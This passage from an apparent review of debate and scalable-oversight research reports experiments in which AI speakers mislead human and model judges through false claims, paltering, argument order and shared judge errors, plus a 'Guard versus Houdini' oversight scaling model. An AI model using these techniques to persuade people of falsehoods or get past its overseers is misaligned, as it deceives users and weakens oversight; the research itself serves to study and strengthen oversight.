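In both studies, longer arguments helped the judge little. In nearly every condition of the February study, judges did at least as well when they saw the solutions without speeches. In the May study, the critic's opening assessment was as useful as a full debate. The stronger judges in the May study never faced two wrong proposers, so it is unknown whether they would have rejected both.

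## What makes human and model judges accept a false claim

In experiments since 2023, people judging arguments they couldn't check often accepted what a single speaker told them, even when it contradicted something they had correctly believed. They were harder to mislead when the speaker had an opponent. Model judges are less predictable. Some are no more accurate after reading a debate, and small ones may change their verdict when the same arguments appear in a different order.

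### Trusting an assistant that is usually right

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), or both. A fifth group read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. GPT-3.5 could read the paragraphs, and when it wrote a single explanation, its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

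| What workers saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was correct | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Workers with an explanation were right 74% of the time overall, about as often as those with the paragraphs (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they accepted 65% of the wrong explanations. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, so they apparently did not become suspicious. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

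In 41% of the cases where workers rejected a wrong explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

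Showing workers explanations for both sides works like a one-round debate. It raised accuracy by 21 points where the single explanation was wrong but lowered it by 14 points where it was right, because workers had to choose between two plausible texts. With a model that is right 78% of the time, the net effect is a loss of about 6 points (0.78 × 14 − 0.22 × 21). On these figures, showing both sides improves accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. Most debate experiments compare debate with a consultant who is right half of the time, which is below that threshold.

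### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

People can appear to supervise a model well without spotting any of its mistakes. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered hard exam questions better than either could alone. Bowman's team partly credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. Researchers led by Gabriel Recchia reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* and proposed a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

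Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model is right on 70%, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person guesses on the rest, they score 40% + 60% × 25% = 55%. If they defer to the model on those questions instead, they score 40% + 60% × 70% = 82%, which is higher than either would score alone. But they accept every mistake the model makes on the questions they can't answer. On questions so hard that they know none of the answers, their score is the model's 70%, and they provide no oversight.

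In the transcripts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern didn't appear in the questions about long stories, which people had too little time to read, so they could rarely know the answer themselves.

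Recchia's team then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also read an argument for each answer scored 73%, which did not differ significantly from the model's score.

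In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. This group was right 73% of the time and the other 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than if it had accepted every answer.

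Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many took the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who found nothing that disputed the model's answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Some increase is reasonable. Suppose that a non-expert would find a contradiction for only one wrong answer in five, and never for a correct one. If the model is right 75% of the time, finding nothing should raise their confidence to

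0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

Judges go wrong when they become much more confident in a claim because a search found no error, since the search may have missed one. GPT-4's research questions didn't improve the search much. Experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The researchers call the result confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They note that the result may not hold for stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds, or for expert judges.

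### Correct beliefs that people gave up

Unlike the freelancers, who had few firm opinions about surgery or Lojban, the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had opinions about their topic, COVID-19. Thirty-four held mainstream views and 34 were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The speakers cited sources, and the judges could ask questions.

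| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate, so debate had a clear advantage over it only among mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the final difference of 4.7 points between the two methods was not significant (p = 0.2).

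To see why consultancy failed, it helps to separate the sessions by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had been right beforehand:

| Consultant argued for | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge accepted the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct | 135 | 90% |
| Correct answer | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong answer | Wrong | 90 | 81% |
| Wrong answer | Correct | 140 | 51% |

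Overall, judges accepted 84% of the correct answers and 63% of the wrong ones. Consultants changed the minds of three quarters of the judges they were right to contradict and half of those they were wrong to contradict. That looks more like deference than the resistance that Rahman and colleagues suggest a disagreeing consultant often provokes. Mainstream judges were especially easy to mislead, with 60% giving up a correct answer when a wrong consultant contradicted it, compared with 39% of sceptics. They may have been readier to trust a speaker that cited scientific sources, but the figures can't show that. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth when models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 people.

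Adding an opponent mainly helped judges keep beliefs that were already correct. Of the judges who were initially right but not confident, 41% changed to the wrong answer after a consultancy, which has no opponent, and 12% did after a debate. Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

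### Debate before 507 people in 2026

Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment after newer models had overtaken GPT-4o, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the speaker. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft exist and that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The debates were about narrower pairs of statements, one consistent with the true general statement and the other with the false one. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it had only funded research and then given up.

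Opus 4.5 had to keep its argument consistent with the general statement on its side. In a printed debate, the speaker for the false side therefore argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Speakers wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, of whom 92 judged an ordinary debate and 80 a consultancy.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
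|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to correct | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from correct to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of judges. Debate misled very few, but consultancy misled slightly more than it corrected. The consultancy judges also became more confident without becoming more accurate. These changes are better evidence for debate than the final accuracies, which differ by nine points between fairly small groups that started at different accuracies.

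The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 42% of the judges still chose the false statement. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among judges who had started with a correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who had started with a false one, who were therefore still wrong more often than not. In another version, judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. Their accuracy was 58%, not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether the corrections carried over.

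Judges were correct more often when they were confident, but many of their confident verdicts were still wrong. Across the ordinary debates and those with a later group discussion, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those held with at least 75% confidence. Among verdicts held with at least 85% confidence, which made up little more than a quarter of the total, one in four was wrong.

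### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates and consultancies to weaker language models. Without further instructions, these models knew most of the answers. To create judges with prior beliefs, the researchers told a model in its instructions to hold either the correct or the false general belief. The results for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, were:

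| Belief given to the judge | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Correct | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

Consultancy moved the scores of both groups with an assigned belief towards 50%, the score of a judge who always accepts what the consultant says. It therefore led some judges to give up correct beliefs and others to give up false ones. Debate moved each group slightly further towards its starting belief, perhaps because every debate contains arguments for that belief, but these shifts were not significant.

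Other models reacted differently. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate (p = 0.044), which shows that a model judge can benefit even when nothing is hidden from it. But when the researchers gave it a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate made no difference without an assigned belief and raised accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false one. All these models are behind the leading ones of late 2026, and they differ too much to support a general conclusion about model judges.

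Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The relevant facts were probably in the model judges' training data, so the debates gave them less new information than they gave the human judges. This would also explain why debate helped the model judges of Khan and colleagues in 2024, when it was about stories the judges couldn't read. Alternatively, the speaker may not have been far enough ahead of the model judges. This would fit the mixed results of Kenton and colleagues in 2024 and the later finding that a critic has to be better than the judge at assessing answers.

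The assigned beliefs are the weakest part of the comparison. The model had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false statement may have been following instructions instead of failing to recognise the better argument. The results without assigned beliefs avoid this problem. The questions were also simple matters of fact, and no expert in the fields had checked the statements.

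On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than people after debate, even though debate had lowered its accuracy and raised theirs. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that models with assigned human profiles judged 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But people did better than models with the hidden stories of Khan and colleagues. Models apparently have the advantage when they can use what they learned in training.

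When more capable model judges err, they usually accept something wrong. Elasky and colleagues compared 20 combinations of judge and set-up on code and puzzles, and in 14 of them, accepting wrong solutions accounted for at least 70% of the judge's mistakes. This happened even though most of the solutions were correct, which gave the judges fewer chances to accept a wrong one. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rejected correct solutions about as often as it accepted wrong ones.

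### The order, length and style of arguments

Small models can be swayed by the order of the arguments, which has nothing to do with the evidence. Carro and colleagues showed each debate to their model judges twice, once in each speaker order. Without an assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%, so it chose the first argument about 70% of the time, whichever statement it supported. With assigned beliefs, Gemma remained more than 90% confident throughout.

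Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly favour the first or second argument. The direction of the bias also varies, since earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that judges favoured the second speaker when the speakers took turns. Averaging over both orders prevents one side from benefiting overall, but doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. If a developer trained a model on verdicts like Gemma's, much of the reward would depend on which argument came first.

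Length has a less regular effect. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, another defended a false answer as forcefully as it could, and a third judged. There were no rebuttals. To give confident mistakes more weight, they calculated

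confidence-weighted override rate = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

A judge's confidence in a verdict is its own rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5 and multiplied by the probability the model assigns to its preferred answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge gets two questions out of ten wrong and has a confidence of 0.6 in each correct verdict. If its confidence in each wrong verdict is 0.9, the confidence-weighted error rate is 1.8 / (1.8 + 4.8) ≈ 27%. If its confidence in each wrong verdict is 0.3, the weighted rate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 4.8) ≈ 11%. The ordinary error rate is 20% in both cases.

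Agarwal and Khanna varied the word limit for both answers from 30 to 300 words. For most models, the rate was lowest at 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, it rose again for Mistral 7B and, more mildly, for Llama and Granite models, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little information for a judge to tell truth from confident falsehood, while long ones give the persuasive speaker more room for rhetoric. Phi-4, one of the larger models, often remained confident when it was wrong.

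Both answers had the same length limit, so this experiment doesn't show that judges prefer the longer of two arguments. It also gave the false side an advantage by asking only that side to persuade. The results are a reason for concern when a dry but correct explanation competes with an emotional falsehood, but they provide little evidence about debates in which both sides try equally hard to persuade.

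Liu and colleagues made a more balanced comparison with human judges in 2026. They generated debates about the culprit in four detective stories and rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias. Some versions added jargon or logical fallacies, some repeated an early framing of the case, and some were longer and gave an extra reason. The rewritten side argued for the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, and neither side could invent facts.

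Among 369 judges, each of whom read one debate, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. The researchers regenerated any rewritten debate that failed to move at least one of six model judges in the intended direction, so a typical rewrite might have a smaller effect. An honest speaker could use the same techniques, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides use them.

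### Whether panels of judges help

If judges make different mistakes, a vote can cancel some of them out. Suppose that each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time, and a majority of nine about 90%. When judges make the same mistakes, extra votes add much less. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that a dishonest speaker could win by exploiting errors that judges make systematically. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

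Different language models share more errors than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

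effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member clearly beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. Giving more weight to more accurate judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors, even when Kohli used the answer key to set the weights. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and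 that using different model families or instructions did not remove the shared errors. Neither result comes from debates, but a speaker whose argument exploited a shared error could probably persuade most of a panel.

Carro and colleagues tried panels in actual debates. Each human panel consisted of three participants who had separately read the same debate. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the experiment. But most of this improvement came from the debate itself, since the individual members had already made a net gain of about 13 points. When people discussed the debate with each other, accuracy stayed at about 62%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

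The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving either two copies the correct general belief and one the false belief, or the reverse. A panel that always kept its majority view would be right about half of the time. Voting after the debate was 53.8% accurate and voting weighted by confidence was 55.3% accurate, neither a significant improvement. When the copies had to discuss the question and agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels where most members started with the correct belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

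In the three-member panels, members who disagreed with the majority often gave in. When agreement was not required, 25% of minority members changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority members. When it was required, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority members gave up correct beliefs somewhat more often than false ones (26% against 18%). Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions can be more persuasive, but the difference was not significant.

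Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models, with different personal profiles, did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority members with a false belief now changed their minds more often than those with a correct one. Since the judges differed in both model and profile, it is unclear which difference helped. The researchers didn't test voting without discussion in these mixed panels, although it had worked best for people and for copies of a single model.

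## Whether more capable models make wrong arguments more convincing

Many of the models in these experiments are already out of date, so the results matter mostly for what they imply about stronger models. Whether models become more persuasive as they become more capable is a separate question from whether their persuasiveness grows faster for false claims than for true ones.

More persuasive models would not make a judge less accurate if true arguments improved at least as much as false ones. Suppose that half the consultants in consultancy argue for the wrong answer, and that the judge believes 80% of the correct consultants and 40% of the wrong ones. If a stronger model raises these shares to 95% and 55%, accuracy stays at 70%, although the judge now accepts more than half of the wrong answers. If the shares instead rise to 85% and 60%, accuracy falls to 62.5%.

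### Size, training and the number of claims

In April 2024, Anthropic compared arguments by three generations of its Claude models. Among both small and large models, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Arguments by the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from arguments by people. Axios' headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), slightly overstates this result, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

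Comparing generations of models can't show what made the later ones more persuasive, because developers change a model's size, data and training together. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried to separate these causes. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with 19 models, the newest from early 2025. The model argued for a set position, and each person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

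To isolate size, the team gave a range of open models identical *post-training*, the adjustments that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Among these models, a tenfold increase in the computation used for the initial training added 1.83 points of persuasion. Across all models, the best estimate was

added persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation / old computation),

so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. Among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference.

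Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues believe they are the same size, but the version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. According to the trend line above, a developer would need about 160 times the computation to get the same gain from size alone. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

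The team then optimised models for persuasion directly. It trained a reward model on real opinion changes from 56,283 conversations, then used best-of-N sampling again, picking the reply predicted to shift opinion most from at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the opinion shift produced by a small, eight-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Models that companies had already tuned gained only about 0.6 points. A judge can therefore face a very persuasive model that is not especially capable in other ways.

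The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. It worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

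More claims also meant a larger share of false ones. The team had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims for accuracy, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
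|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Largest Llama model told to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or more than six, would be false. The average conversation in the experiments contained about one false claim.

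The false claims were apparently a by-product of making so many claims, not what persuaded people. Telling the Llama model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the team accounted for the total number of claims. So a developer who rewards persuasiveness may get more false claims that add nothing to the model's persuasiveness.

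These political questions had no correct answers, so the experiments show that models can become better at changing opinions, but not whether people became more or less likely to be right.

### Faster than champion debaters

A year later, newer models were clearly more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants discussed ten British policy proposals with either a person or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

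| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control, points | Lead of the models, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid to research them for an average of eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the experiments on attitudes to these proposals before the canvassers joined, none of the 275 people who argued had an estimated effect above the models' average.

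Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the models that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed the debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what a model would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

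The gap in persuasiveness between the models and the coached debaters disappeared when the team held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, whereas unrestricted models wrote 294 words in less than a second. The restrictions cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. People also rated the restricted models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, while their ratings of how well the model understood them dropped only about half as much.

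The restriction changed the length of messages, the delay and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which one mattered. The number of claims is the most likely cause. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people barely noticed them. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that the speaker had lied.

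Most of the debate experiments cap the length of arguments, which removes much of the advantage a model gets from writing more. Judges may therefore do worse in ordinary use, where models have no such limit, than those experiments suggest. A developer who fears being misled can easily impose a similar cap.

### The same speaker for right and wrong answers

To test whether a more capable persuader helps false answers more than true ones, researchers need questions with known answers and a persuader who argues for both. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz with 888 people. Each person answered ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others discussed each question over chat with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or another person. The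 persuader tried to steer them to an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders were paid for successful persuasion.

| Speaker | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude and the human persuaders were both more successful when they argued for right answers, as one would expect when many quiz takers already know them. But Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). Relative to the accuracy of quiz takers who worked alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. With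 an even mix of right and wrong advice, people who listened to Claude would have done slightly worse than those who had no help.

Part of this difference arises because a persuader whom people already follow to the right answer 85% of the time has little room to improve. On a log-odds scale, which adjusts for this ceiling, the difference is much smaller, with Claude's lead at about 0.31 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. For a judge, however, the ceiling is real, as it was in the 2024 consultancies.

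Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3. When DeepSeek argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders on the same types of question. For right answers, the difference was small and not significant. The human figures came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison isn't randomised. Comparing two models with a group of people also doesn't show how persuasiveness changes as models become more capable, and neither model is close to today's best.

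Over the ten questions, the quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude to a wrong answer, by about 1.6 points per question, while their readiness to follow it to a right one did not fall significantly. After someone had seen Claude argue for an answer that they were at least 80% sure was wrong, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A similar experience with a human persuader made no difference. Repeated contact may thus protect judges, but only if they sometimes know the answer and can tell that the model is wrong.

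Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude's confident language helped it persuade, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". The 2026 experiments with debaters don't support this as a general explanation, since those models used fewer such words than people did and still won.

### When models may lie, and when they may not

In the conspiracy experiments mentioned earlier, Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant defending a falsehood. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

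| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except under the accuracy instruction in the third row, these models had permission to lie, and arguing for the truth did not consistently produce a larger average change than arguing against it. It did produce more large changes. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

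In the table, belief rose by an average of about 20 points when Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory and fell by about 20 when they argued against it. Both effects were seven or eight points larger than with standard GPT-4o. This suggests that newer models are more persuasive in both directions, and that neither effect has clearly grown more than the other. The comparison is rough because Costello and colleagues recruited the groups separately and changed parts of the design.

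The share of false claims a model made didn't determine how persuasive it was. Claude increased belief in the theories the most, yet only 41% of the claims it made in favour of them were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the political experiments, in which false claims were a by-product.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly changed how effective it was at arguing against them. The drop was partly because the model did not argue for the theory at all in 15% of the conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments were also only 64% as effective as before.

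Some of that remaining effect came from *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The model selected suggestive facts and left out the context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points. Similarly, the consultant in 2024 supported a wrong answer with genuine quotations. A judge who checks every claim can still reach a false conclusion, and needs someone to supply the missing facts.

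After the unguarded GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims lowered participants' belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging for debate, where an opponent can rebut false claims. But the researchers also told participants that the first conversation had misled them, and no judge in a debate gets that information from a neutral party.

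GPT-5.2 mostly refused when instructed to promote a theory, unlike the other three recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. It complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief therefore fell by 14 points even when the researchers had asked the model to increase it. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false. All four models were among the most advanced when the researchers tested them, so capability alone doesn't explain this difference.

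### Unable to argue for falsehoods, or unwilling

Models have sometimes argued worse for wrong answers than for right ones, as GPT-4 did in 2023 and the ratings by side showed in 2024. One possible reason is a lack of skill, since defending a wrong answer is harder when the speaker has to find a story that fits the evidence and avoid contradicting itself. Another is the honesty training discussed earlier, which may lead a model to concede or argue weakly.

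If limited skill explains the gap, stronger models should close it, and judges who did well against older models will be misled more often. If honesty training explains it, the gap should depend on how developers train their models, and it could persist or even widen as that training improves. But the gap would disappear in a model whose honesty training had failed, and researchers study debate largely to prepare for such a model.

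In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a model's own views. They used 145 moral dilemmas and disputed questions without a correct answer. To find out what a model believed, they asked it each question five times and took the most common response. They kept only questions on which every model's view stayed the same when they rephrased the question. OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated each other, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

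All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. The advantage also appeared in consultancy. Carro and colleagues think this supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

However, when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without knowing which one matched the model's belief, it tended to find the arguments *against* that belief clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence. Poor skill or half-hearted effort would not easily explain these differences.

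The judge's own opinions may explain both results. Haiku chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing or how well. If it shared the other models' moral views, which is plausible for models with similar training, then a speaker arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. The speaker would then win more often without arguing any better. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they don't suggest that these beliefs might account for the speakers' advantage.

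Before some of the debates, the researchers also described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's and let the model choose a side. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched sides without such a description.

The conspiracy experiments test honesty training more directly, because they used GPT-4o both with and without its safeguards. Removing the safeguards increased its effect in favour of the theories by only 1.7 points, which was not significant, so they did little to limit this model's persuasiveness when the instructions allowed lying. GPT-5.2's refusals must come largely from how OpenAI trained it, and they kept a capable model from making a case that its rivals made effectively. Neither comparison involved an opponent or a hidden text, so they don't show why GPT-4-Turbo did worse on the wrong side of the story questions.

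The story debates of 2024 also suggested that the advantage of arguing for the truth may grow with capability, as long as judges can verify the evidence. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate also favoured the truth, although this constrained the speaker rather than helping judges check the evidence. When models could invent evidence freely, the advantage disappeared. These results suggest that the rules on evidence will matter at least as much as the models' capability.

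### How oversight fares as the gap widens

These experiments mostly varied the speaker, but supervision depends on how far the speaker is ahead of the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to express the effect of this gap as a curve in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, who supervises, and a *Houdini*, who tries to get past the Guard. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. Each model has a separate Elo rating for each role, and the difference between the two players' ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning, using the same formula as for the 2024 debaters.

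They then relate these ratings to general ability. Below some level g₁, a model is too weak to play at all and its rating is flat. Above a higher level g₂, it plays as well as anyone can and its rating is flat again. Between the two, the rating rises in a straight line,

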